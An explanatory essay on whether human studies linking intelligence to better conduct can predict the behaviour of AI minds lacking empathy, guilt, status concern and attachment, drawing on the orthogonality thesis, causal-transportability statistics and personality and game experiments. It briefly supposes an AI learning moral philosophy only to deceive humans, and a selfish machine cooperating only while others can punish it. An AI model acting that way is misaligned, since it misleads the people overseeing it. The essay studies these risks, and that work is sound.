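# Shared Human Motives and What Studies of Intelligence and Morality Can Show About Other Minds

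## What does the argument claim, and whom does it answer?

Psychologists and criminologists have asked for about a century whether people who do better on intelligence tests also behave better. On average they behave somewhat better, in that they commit fewer crimes and tend to cooperate more. As AI systems have become more capable, several writers have applied this pattern to machines. They reason that if smarter people are morally better, then a machine much smarter than any person should be very good.

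One reply to this hopeful inference is that the studies compare people with other people, and nearly everyone has some empathy, capacity for guilt, concern for status and attachment to others. An artificial mind might have none of these, so the pattern among people could be real and still give us no evidence about such a mind.

### Who draws the hopeful inference

Alan Thompson makes the plainest version of the argument in *Solace* (2025). He advised the families of child prodigies before turning to AI, and he uses evidence about prodigies to draw conclusions about AI. His main evidence comes from the Defining Issues Test, which scores how someone reasons about moral dilemmas. Two children with IQs above 160 scored 48 and 50, university students averaged about 44, and GPT-4, a language model (an AI system that first learns to predict human text), scored about 56. Thompson concludes that "ethical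 sophistication scales with intelligence, in silicon as in carbon". However, two children are a very small sample, and the test measures only what someone says about a dilemma, which may differ from what they would do in one.

Others reach much the same conclusion from history. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, holds that humanity got better because it got smarter, and expects machines to continue the trend. The economist Scott Sumner also thinks ethics rises with intelligence, according to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a blog post replying to him. Its author guesses that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from human trends. The author gives better than 90% odds that cooperative agents will dominate the future, but asks whether they will cooperate with humans. People know the objections to factory farming, yet their treatment of chickens seems to depend more on cost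 than on insight. This worry would apply even if every artificial mind had human motives, so it is separate from the reply about shared motives.

In March 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a more guarded position in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He was then working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He was answering the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The stock example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Aaronson accepts that such a thing could exist, and compares it to people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but it normally took some effort to separate their intelligence and their goals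 that far. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so he calls his own view the Pretty Large Angle Thesis. He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of orthogonality, on which learning does nothing to improve anyone's goals.

His reason is that education, besides helping people get what they want, has improved what they want by widening their circles of empathy. He credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter people. He grants that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive humans and never apply that learning to its own directive, but he doesn't think this would be trivial.

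Aaronson expects the objection that all this is human metaphor, and it has some force, since a circle of empathy can only widen in someone who has one. A reader commented under the post that evolution gave people their empathic and competitive drives, whereas engineers will program an AI's drives, and Aaronson praised the comment. He also argues, without relying on human history, that powerful AI systems may turn out to have partial or malleable goals and never pursue a single aim to the exclusion of everything else, a claim that evidence about AI systems can test.

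The sharpest challenge came from an anonymous commenter in an online discussion of AI risk, who wrote that higher IQ goes with less violence and crime, and that people who believe the orthogonality thesis had not engaged enough with the research showing this. Another participant replied that big rockets blow up less often than small ones, yet nobody should hastily build a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V and trust it to be safe. The commenter reasonably countered that big rockets are safer because their makers spend more on testing them, and that nothing similar seems to explain why smarter brains should be safer. If the thesis is true of machines, there ought to be a positive explanation of why it apparently fails for people.

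This is a fair demand, and the argument from shared motives is an attempt to meet it.

### What the public expects

The hopeful inference that a more intelligent machine will be more moral is also close to common sense, at least in Britain. For *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Simon Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine experiments with preregistered analyses and nearly 4,000 participants, most of them British. In one pilot, some participants read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human, and others read that experts do not expect this. The first group rated the morality of future AI at 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second rated it at 2.57.

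In other experiments, participants rated either an AI named OmegaAI or a man named Tom. They then read that a breakthrough in machine learning had rapidly and drastically raised OmegaAI's intelligence, or that a pill had done the same for Tom, and gave their ratings again. Ratings of morality rose, and they rose more for the AI than for Tom.

Myers and Everett split morality in two, because participants might only have meant that a smarter AI would know more about morality, which would be reasonable. Moral competence covered knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. On that definition, an agent can become more intelligent whatever its goal is. Participants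 still expected more moral motivation, with a standardised effect of 1.07 for the AI (large, by the usual conventions) and 0.56 for Tom (medium). In the last experiment, the researchers asked how the upgrade would change each trait. People expected both to rise, competence more than motivation, and about equally in the human and the AI. Expected motivation was also the stronger predictor of trust.

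The public, however, holds a weaker version of this view than Thompson does. Even after the optimistic forecast, participants in the pilot expected AI to be less moral than a human, rating it −1.16 on a scale from −3 to 3. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, a little under the scale's midpoint of 3. Participants in the British experiments did not consistently associate greater intelligence with less danger, since perceived danger rose with intelligence in some experiments, fell in others and sometimes did not change.

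These findings all come from short written descriptions of imaginary agents, and the reasons for people's answers are unclear. Participants may assume that decent developers will make an advanced AI behave well. Myers and Everett find this hard to reconcile with the upgrade experiments, where the text mentioned only a gain in intelligence, and with the similar answers about Tom. They also suggest that people may believe intelligence and morality go together in humans and apply that belief to AI. If so, participants are making the inference that proponents of the argument from shared motives dispute.

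### Intelligence, final goals and the social motives

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In studies of people, the word means whatever cognitive tests measure, which overlaps with Bostrom's sense but is not quite the same. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most parents want their child to be happy. Money is not a final goal for most people, because they want it as a means to other things.

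Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone could be intelligent even if his preferences were irrational. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. The man could still be flawless at predicting and planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis means by "intelligence".

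The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It allows some exceptions (a very stupid system may have no room for very complicated goals), and it does not imply that every combination is equally common or equally easy to build. So a correlation between intelligence and good conduct among people does not refute it, and the commenter who said that it fails for people was asking a slightly different question. The thesis also does not establish how likely any combination is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to concluding that the risk from AI is large enough to worry about in practice just because strange motives in AI are conceivable.

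Four human motives matter for what follows.

- **Empathy** is feeling something of what another person feels, and being moved by it. A woman sees a stranger's child fall off a bicycle, winces, and goes over to help.
- **Guilt** is the discomfort of having wronged someone, and it pushes people to put things right. A driver who has scraped a parked car in an empty street leaves a note under the wiper.
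- **Concern for status** is wanting to stand well in the eyes of others. A man who tips badly when he eats alone tips well in front of his colleagues.
- **Attachment** is a bond to particular people, whose absence or suffering hurts. A father drives through the night because his daughter has fallen ill at university.

Together these are the social motives. They make other people matter to someone before that person has begun to reason about right and wrong. A person can have these motives without being moral. For example, bullies care about status, and attachment leads people to give jobs to their cousins.

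### The argument in five steps

The reply to the hopeful inference can now be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nearly all people have the social motives to some degree.
2. The effect of intelligence on conduct may depend on those motives.
3. Studies of people cannot remove the motives to see what happens without them.
4. Some possible minds lack the social motives.
5. Therefore studies of people do not show what intelligence does to conduct in those minds.

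The argument depends most on premise 2. Suppose someone is tempted to tell a lie that would get a friend fired. Intelligence helps this person foresee the friend's distress and the chance of being caught. If they would feel guilty, foreseeing the distress gives them a reason not to lie. Someone without guilt or empathy could foresee the same distress and not be deterred by it. The risk of being caught would still matter to them, but a more intelligent liar can reduce that risk. Greater foresight could therefore make a person more honest or better at lying, depending on whether they feel guilt and empathy.

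People who believe that clever people are nicer sometimes explain it in a way that fits premise 2 rather well. One forum commenter reasoned that most people are already nice to somebody, and that they are nasty because they wrongly believe nastiness makes sense or because they lack self-control. The commenter thought both failings were probably rarer among clever people. If that is right, intelligence helps people act on kindness they already have. The explanation doesn't cover what intelligence would do in a mind that had no kindness to begin with.

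Social motives might provide the explanation that the commenter on criminology asked for, by doing for clever people something like what testing does for large rockets. The parallel is loose, because testing budgets grow with the rocket, while the argument does not depend on cleverer people having more empathy. They might just use the same empathy better.

Premise 4 comes from Bostrom, who says that in a space of all possible minds, human minds would form "a small and fairly tight cluster". He gives the example of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, but whose brains an observer might be unable to tell apart. An intelligent alien from a social species would also be a product of evolution, so Bostrom thinks it might well show loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and some concern for its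 reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, "not even to the slightest degree". Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point. It traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe. If human ideals depend that much on the details of primate history, a mind with a different history could easily lack them.

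Bostrom goes further and says that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. He wrote this in 2012, before companies were training AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing, which may well give them something like human motives. This possibility doesn't refute Premise 4, which claims only that minds without those motives are possible. But we can't apply the argument to a particular AI system until we know whether that system lacks them.

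The link between Bostrom's passage on the cluster and intelligence research comes from an answer on a discussion forum, since the passage itself does not discuss that research. Someone had asked whether intelligence and goals are correlated in humans and what that would imply for AI. The reply was that it would imply very little, because humans occupy an extremely tiny region in the space of possible designs, and a correlation among them would probably reflect how they happen to be spread over that region. This point about sampling would apply to almost any human trait. The five-step argument is more specific because it includes a factor that hardly varies within the region and a way the correlation might depend on it.

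Evidence about people bears most directly on premises 1 and 3. If some people have little or no empathy or guilt, researchers can study those people, and the evidence applies more widely than the argument allows.

The premises leave open whether intelligence without social motives is amoral. Premise 2 is only that the effect of intelligence "may" depend on the motives. Similarly, a company that has tested a drug only on adults does not know whether it harms infants. The argument also applies to pessimists, because someone who cites brilliant swindlers as proof that a superintelligence would be wicked is generalising from people, just as Thompson does.

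The stronger conclusion needs a separate argument, and the philosopher Leonard Dung offers one in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He argues that if a system has a single final goal that doesn't include morality, then in most situations replacing that goal with a moral one would be bad by the standard of its current goal. For example, a footballer's desire for his team to win gives him no reason to start wanting something else. Philosophers who think that reason itself can move an agent to act well will reject this argument, and studies of IQ and crime won't settle the disagreement.

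## How can a trait that everyone shares affect a correlation without appearing in it?

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses a light switch to explain why people overlook background causes. The light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb, but people call flipping the switch the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met.

Suppose someone surveys ten thousand houses, all with power. The position of the switch will predict almost perfectly whether the light is on, but power will not predict it at all, because every house has it. The survey also provides no evidence about what the switch would do in a house without power. In the argument from shared motives, intelligence is like the switch and the social motives are like the power supply. Whether the motives really work this way is a separate, factual question.

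If every adult in a country smoked 20 cigarettes a day, some would get lung cancer and others would not, and researchers comparing the two groups might conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explains in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that when everyone has the same exposure to a necessary cause, studies within the population miss it and find only markers of susceptibility.

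The philosopher Mackie (1965) explains this in *Causes and Conditions* with the idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now rather than earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation can't be the answer, even though its effect on his skin was the same. For Mackie, a claim such as "intelligence improves conduct" is short for a claim about some field, here human beings, so applying it to a mind without human motives changes the field.

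### The sum that a study can recover

A simple equation makes the problem exact. Let M be how morally someone behaves, I their intelligence and S the strength of their social motives:

M = a + bI + cS + dIS

Intelligence, I, is measured in standard deviations from the human average (one standard deviation is about 15 IQ points). Social motives, S, are scaled so that a typical person has 1 and a mind with no social motives has 0. Then a is the baseline, b is the effect of one standard deviation of intelligence in a mind without social motives, and c is the effect of the motives at average intelligence. The interaction, d, is how much each unit of S adds to the effect of intelligence.

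Collecting the terms that contain I gives

M = (a + cS) + (b + dS)I

so the slope on intelligence is b + dS. If everyone has S = 1, researchers can estimate two numbers, a + c and b + d, but they cannot split either sum into its parts. A bigger sample doesn't help, because each new person only makes the same two sums more precise.

In two invented cases, motives don't change what intelligence does in the additive model, so d is zero, but they do change it in the interacting model.

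| | b | d | Slope in people (S = 1) | Slope without social motives (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interacting model | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Both models fit the human data equally well, but they disagree about minds without social motives. In such minds, each standard deviation of intelligence improves conduct by 0.2 in the additive model and worsens it by 0.1 in the interacting model. At ten standard deviations above the human average, the additive model gives a gain of 2 and the interacting model a loss of 1.

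Even if the additive model is right and the slope carries over to a mind with no social motives, that mind's level of M will be lower than an equally intelligent person's by the amount c. If c were 1, such a mind would need five extra standard deviations of intelligence to behave as well as an average person. More intelligent minds of this kind would still behave better than less intelligent ones, but people deciding whether to trust a machine will probably care more about how it compares with a human. Studies of people with the same S cannot measure c, because they recover only the sum a + c.

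The equation also treats the slope as an effect of intelligence. But a real correlation might come partly from upbringing or schooling, which would further weaken the hopeful inference.

### A constant, a narrow range and an unmeasured variable

People differ in empathy and guilt, so treating S as constant is a simplification. If S instead ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, the slope in the interacting model is 0.11 among people with the weakest motives and 0.29 among those with the strongest. In the additive model, it is 0.2 for everyone. Researchers can therefore tell the two models apart by measuring S, and studies of intelligence in people with little empathy or guilt are attempts at this test.

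The interaction is harder to estimate when S varies less. If S ran only from 0.95 to 1.05 instead of from 0.7 to 1.3, a sixth of the width, researchers would need about 36 times as many people to estimate the interaction equally well. Extrapolating to S = 0 is even less certain. With S spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.3 and unrelated to intelligence, the margin of error for the slope at S = 0 is about six times that for the slope at the human average.

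That calculation assumes that the slope changes linearly all the way down to S = 0. Suppose instead that it follows the interacting model down to S = 0.5 and stays at 0.05 below that, because motives that weak have no influence on how anyone uses their intelligence. This threshold model fits everyone between 0.7 and 1.3 as well as the straight line does, but at zero it gives a slope of 0.05 instead of −0.1. Guilt might also restrain people only above some minimum strength, in which case the slope could drop to −0.5 below that point. No amount of data on people in the observed range would settle which model is right. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) treats the general problem by separating the part of a scale that the data cover from the part they don't.

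The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case against inferring causes from a limited range of variation. *Diversity and its causes* recounts that he had attacked the psychologist Arthur Jensen for attributing a difference in average IQ between black and white people to genes. He then asked more generally what anyone can infer from an analysis of variance, which divides the differences within a population among their sources. Lewontin (2006), a reprint of his 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, calls the method a "local analysis" because its results depend on which genes and environments the population contains.

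In one of Lewontin's examples, a trait rises with temperature at different rates in two genotypes, so their lines cross on a graph. Averaged over all temperatures, neither genotype scores higher. But if most of the population lives in the cold, one genotype will look consistently better, and the analysis will show very little interaction between genes and temperature. Lewontin also plotted the survival of real fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and the lines for different genotypes crossed repeatedly.

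He also points out that genes may account for little of the variation in a trait either because they have little influence on it or because everyone carries the same versions of genes that matter a great deal. The analysis cannot distinguish these two cases. The same is true of the social motives. If differences in empathy explained little of the difference in people's conduct, empathy might be unimportant, or people might all have about the same amount of it.

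The problem is milder if S varies among people but nobody has measured it. If S is unrelated to intelligence and averages 1, a study will again find a slope of 0.2, which is now an average over people with different slopes. But researchers could still collect data on S. Unlike a constant S, it may even leave traces in the data they already have. If c is 1, the interacting model implies that conduct varies more among intelligent people than among less intelligent ones, whereas the additive model implies the same spread at every level of intelligence.

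Statisticians can also calculate how large a difference in an unmeasured trait would be needed to overturn a result. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) does this for the effect of family planning on women's employment in Nigeria and Senegal. The calculation allows the trait to be more or less common among the women the result is meant for than among similar women in the study. The conclusion could fail once the ratio between the two frequencies passed about 2 in Nigeria and 1.4 in Senegal. The ratio is meaningful only if the study included people at every level of the trait. If nobody in the study has S = 0, the ratio is infinite for a population of minds with S = 0.

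### Is "cannot show" too strong?

No study of people who all have S = 1 can determine b, so the words are right in one sense. But evidence can make an answer more likely without determining it. Suppose b is either −0.1 or 0.2 and d is either 0 or 0.3, with all four pairs equally likely before anyone looks at the data.

| b | d | Slope in people (b + d) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
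| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The chance that b is positive starts at 1/2. Learning only that the human slope is positive rules out the top row. In two of the three remaining rows, b is positive, so the chance rises to 2/3. Human data can therefore be weak evidence about minds without social motives.

Then a better study finds that the slope is exactly 0.2. Two rows remain, one with each value of b, and the chance goes back to 1/2. The more exact result is less encouraging because it rules out a slope of 0.5, which "positive" had left open and which in this example could only come from a positive b.

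These figures depend on the starting odds. With b still evenly split, someone who was 90% sure that d is zero should be 90% sure that b is positive after learning that the slope is 0.2. Someone who gave d = 0 only a 10% chance should be 10% sure that b is positive. So two people can reason correctly from the same correlation and still disagree about machines. They began with different views about whether motives change what intelligence does, and the correlation gives neither of them a reason to change those views.

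Evidence that doesn't determine an answer can still put bounds on it. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) gives an example with almost the same structure as the equation above. A policy has been tried at two sites, one with neither of two local conditions and one with both. Comparing the trials gives the sum of the two conditions' influences on the policy's effect. That is enough to predict the effect at a site with twice as much of both conditions, but not at a site with only one. But if the sum is 1.2 and neither influence can be larger than 1, each must lie between 0.2 and 1.

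The human slope is b + d = 0.2, where d is the interaction. If d is between −0.1 and 0.1, b is between 0.1 and 0.3, so it must be positive. If d could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, b could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. We can therefore infer the sign of b from the human slope only if we already know that the interaction is smaller in magnitude than the slope.

Statisticians have names for this middle ground. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a result "partially transportable" if evidence from elsewhere at least narrows the range in which a probability can lie. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses an adjustable number to set how far outcomes in the new population may differ from those in the study. Researchers get more precision only by making stronger assumptions. At one extreme, the study's result carries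 over exactly, and at the other, it is limited only by the outcome scale.

### What would license the transfer?

Pearl and Bareinboim observe in *External Validity* (2014) that the literature on carrying results from one population to another consists mostly of "threats", or things that could go wrong. Scholars seldom state the "licensing assumptions" under which a result would carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that scholars look prudent when they cite a threat but invite criticism when they state an assumption. The argument from shared motives is such a threat, and it is fair to ask its proponents what would answer it.

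Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes, mark each place where the two populations might differ, and work out whether the available data are enough to determine the result for the new population. In their simplest example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

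This works for social motives too, as long as the study includes people at the levels found in the target population. Take a town where three quarters of the people have S = 0.8 and the rest have S = 1.2. Under the interacting model, the slopes for the two groups are 0.14 and 0.26, and the weighted average is 0.17. For a mind at S = 0, the same calculation needs the slope at zero, which nobody has measured. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) lists a requirement that is not met here, that a large enough trial must include people with every combination of relevant traits found in the new population. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) similarly notes that researchers cannot adjust for a variable that completely separates the study from its target, such as hospital type when they apply results from teaching hospitals to community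 clinics.

Pearl and Bareinboim also warn against treating one variable as a stand-in for another. If researchers use language skill in place of age, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill may be quite different ages and respond differently to the treatment. Questionnaires carry the same risk, because an artificial agent might get a high empathy score through a process that has nothing to do with feeling empathy. And if the two populations might differ at every point in the diagram, no findings from one can be applied to the other. The equation above relies on the favorable assumption that an artificial mind differs from a person only in S and shares the same a, b, c and d.

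Pearl and Bareinboim also note that researchers can justify further inferences if they can assume that certain causes do not interact. The hopeful inference would assume that a given increase in intelligence has the same effect on conduct however strong the social motives are, even if they are absent, and that the new mind is otherwise like a person in the relevant ways. In the equation, this means that d is zero and b is the same for people and the new mind. These assumptions justify only an inference about the slope. Predicting how well the mind would behave also requires c.

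Applying a study's results to other minds without including the shared motives in the analysis amounts to assuming that those motives make no difference. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, used a trial in which people received text messages offering either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a walk-in clinic. They discarded the women's data and used the men's to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. The standard approaches overestimated the benefit of the kits because the kits worked better for men. Zivich and colleagues point out that using men as stand-ins for women assumes the effect is exactly the same for both. When they added accurate information about the difference, their estimate nearly matched the one from the full trial. They had that information only because the full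 trial had included women, and nobody has an equivalent trial of minds without social motives.

Many statisticians assume that direct effects are more likely to matter than interactions, which Boyarsky and colleagues call the effect hierarchy principle. They tested it on seven experiments with small loans, hiding one country's result and predicting it from the other six. When they limited interactions in this way and added two other restrictions, the predicted effect on household revenue in Bosnia lay between 37 and 127, and the actual estimate was 80. For Morocco, whose lending conditions were less like those in the other experiments, the same assumptions gave a range from about −1,650 to 4,760. The Bosnian range included zero once they allowed for sampling error, and so did the range they got after removing any one of the six source countries.

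Lewontin rejects the principle and calls the belief that interactions are usually minor a "pure a priori prejudice". He also does not accept a small measured interaction as proof that the assumption is safe, because studies over a restricted range usually underestimate interaction severely.

Whether the principle rules out the interacting model also depends on the units of S. If S runs from 0 for no social motives to 1 for a typical person, b must be at least 0.1 for the interaction to be no larger than the direct effect of intelligence, which rules out the interacting model. But statisticians often measure a variable in standard deviations from its average. If S is spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3, one standard deviation is about 0.17, and the interaction shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05, well below the direct effect of 0.2. The interacting model then easily satisfies the principle, even though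 its slope at S = 0 is still −0.1.

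## What have studies of human intelligence and morality found?

A correlation between intelligence and good conduct can arise in two ways. More intelligent people may have stronger social motives, such as empathy or guilt, and so behave better. Or people may have much the same motives whatever their intelligence, and more intelligent people may do more good because they are better at noticing who needs help and predicting the effects of their actions.

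The two explanations have different consequences for a mind without social motives. Suppose intelligence has no effect of its own on conduct, but more intelligent people happen to feel more empathy. Researchers will find a positive slope that is entirely due to empathy, and a mind that cannot feel empathy will not behave better as it becomes more intelligent. If intelligence makes better use of equal motives, the slope is the sum b + d described above, and researchers cannot tell from it what intelligence would do alone. Personality questionnaires mainly provide evidence about whether more intelligent people have stronger motives. Studies of games, donations and crimes measure what people do, but most do not separate the two explanations.

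### Do abler people have stronger social motives?

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits. The most relevant here is agreeableness, the tendency to get along with others, which is almost unrelated to intelligence. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim and colleagues (2022) pooled 272 samples with 162,636 people. Openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at .20, which means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence are, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average in openness. Neuroticism was next, at −.09, and agreeableness had a weaker correlation than either.

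In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report that two parts of agreeableness correlate with mental abilities in opposite directions, a pattern that an average near zero could hide. They describe compassion as willingness to spend energy on people outside the family, and politeness as following social rules of conduct. Compassion correlated .26 with general mental ability, while politeness correlated −.12 with inductive reasoning and −.16 with quantitative reasoning. Stanek and Ones suggest that holding back rude or belligerent behaviour uses up mental resources, or that abler people need good manners less to get what they want. Compassion may be less of a drain on balance, because it builds goodwill that a person can rely on later.

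On this reading, more able people care more about others and are just less deferential. But the compassion figure comes almost entirely from one survey, Project Talent, which tested American high school students in 1960. In an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones repeat the calculations without it and find these correlations with general mental ability:

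| Trait | All samples | People | Without Project Talent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 329,621 | −.01 | 329,621 |
| Compassion | .26 | 357,568 | −.01 | 3,021 |
| Politeness | .00 | 7,747 | .00 | 7,747 |

Project Talent supplied 99% of the people behind the compassion figure. The other 16 samples are small, but their 90% confidence interval runs from −.08 to .06, so a true correlation of .26 is unlikely in them. Another 42 samples, with about 42,000 people, give a correlation of −.07 between compassion and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Project Talent was large and representative, so its result deserves some weight. But it comes from one questionnaire that teenagers in one country filled in more than sixty years ago, and the brighter ones may have been quicker to see which answers looked good.

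The evidence on politeness is also thin. Its correlation with quantitative reasoning comes from only three samples, and it has no correlation with general mental ability. The results for narrower traits are also inconclusive. People with higher ability describe themselves as a little less modest (−.13). People with more general verbal knowledge describe themselves as slightly less manipulative (.13), while people who produce ideas quickly describe themselves as slightly more so (.15). *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) found a correlation of −.24 between ability and agreeableness in 299 Spanish psychology students, but it disappeared when the ability tests and the personality scales were analysed separately.

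All these studies compare people using self-reports. The participants differ in how much compassion they report, but nearly all have felt some.

Very intelligent people could still be unusual even if the correlation across the population is weak. In *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, Fries, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, and compared them with three groups (German speakers, online volunteers and students) totalling more than 112,000 people. Mensa members scored 0.28 to 0.73 standard deviations higher, depending on the comparison group, on honesty-humility, the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them.

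The same members scored 0.27 to 0.73 standard deviations lower on emotionality. This trait includes dependence on others for support and sentimentality, which is roughly how strongly someone feels bonds with others. They were also less sociable, by more than one standard deviation in two of the three comparisons. So they describe themselves as fairer than average but less attached to people, which does not fit the idea that all social motives rise together with intelligence.

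The result on honesty also differs from earlier findings. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results), cites work in which honesty-humility was unrelated to cognitive ability. Perhaps fairness increases only near the top of the ability range. It seems at least as likely that Mensa attracts a particular kind of clever person, and that a particular kind of member agrees to spend up to an hour on a survey. Fries and colleagues compared Mensa members with non-members, and people in both groups had ordinary human attachments and were willing to answer questions about them.

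*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* concerns malice, which might be related to intelligence even if kindness mostly isn't. It pools 143 studies of three traits: narcissism (feeling superior to others and wanting to dominate them), Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation) and psychopathy (a cluster that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness). Psychopathy correlated −.075 with intelligence in 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about .02, in roughly 1,900 and 2,600 people, and neither differed reliably from zero. Heartlessness seems to be about as common among very intelligent people as among everyone else.

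The small negative link between psychopathy and intelligence came from impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime. Superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence. The true link may be larger. When the author combined raw scores from seven studies, with 966 people in total, the correlation was −.32. Each study alone may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal a link that strong. The author still has more confidence in the larger analysis, which found the small link.

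Many of these participants were offenders or patients, and some probably had very little remorse, so the range of social motives was wider than in most research. But the correlation shows only whether callous people are more or less intelligent than others. Finding out whether intelligent callous people behave better than less intelligent ones requires studies that first divide people by callousness.

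### Can the two explanations come apart in one study?

*Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 759 Chinese students, who took a test of abstract reasoning and answered questions about how empathic they were and how much they helped relatives, friends and strangers. Intelligence correlated .30 with empathy and .29 with helping. When Guo and colleagues held empathy constant, which amounts to comparing equally empathic students, the effect of intelligence on helping shrank by about 29%.

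If the results are taken at face value, more intelligent students had somewhat stronger motives to help, and they also helped more than other students with equally strong motives. However, the students reported their own empathy and helping, and those who wanted to look good might have exaggerated both. The empathy score also included questions about seeing things from another person's point of view, which is partly an intellectual skill, so some of its link with intelligence may reflect thinking ability rather than motive.

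Guo and colleagues also found that the slope depended on mindfulness, a tendency to pay attention to the present moment. Each extra point on the reasoning test went with 0.67 more points of helping among less mindful students, but 0.29 fewer among more mindful ones. The researchers had predicted that mindfulness would strengthen the link, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is confirmed, the slope can change sign even among ordinary students who all have some empathy.

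### When does cooperation pay?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a selfish person who plays once has no reason to cooperate.

Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate. If a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, and each round has a probability p of leading to another, then cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − p) on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as profitable once p reaches 1/2. Someone who cares only about money will cooperate in such a game if they realize this.

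In 2008 the economist Garett Jones pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Jones compared universities, and those with higher scores may also have richer or more trusting students. The forum post *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* applies the argument from shared motives to this result and concludes that it has no implications for an AI or an alien without our motivations.

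Later experiments suggest why more intelligent groups cooperate more. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2018), people of higher and lower intelligence played in separate groups. Both sets of groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to almost full in the more intelligent groups and declined in the less intelligent ones. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the difference disappeared.

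The blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015) quotes estimates of the strategies players used in an experiment of the same kind. The probability of defecting in every round was above 50% for low scorers and about zero for high scorers. About 67% of the time, high scorers used strategies that reward cooperation and punish betrayal, compared with 45% for low scorers.

Since the groups started out equally cooperative, the more intelligent players probably did not start with kinder motives. They seem to have learned faster that cooperating earned them more. This is good evidence that intelligence can improve conduct even when motives are equal, but the motive here may have been money. If so, the forum author's conclusion is too strong, because a selfish machine could make the same calculation and cooperate for the same reason. It would have that reason only while its partners could punish it and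 it expected to meet them again. In these experiments, every player faced other humans who had exactly as much power as they did.

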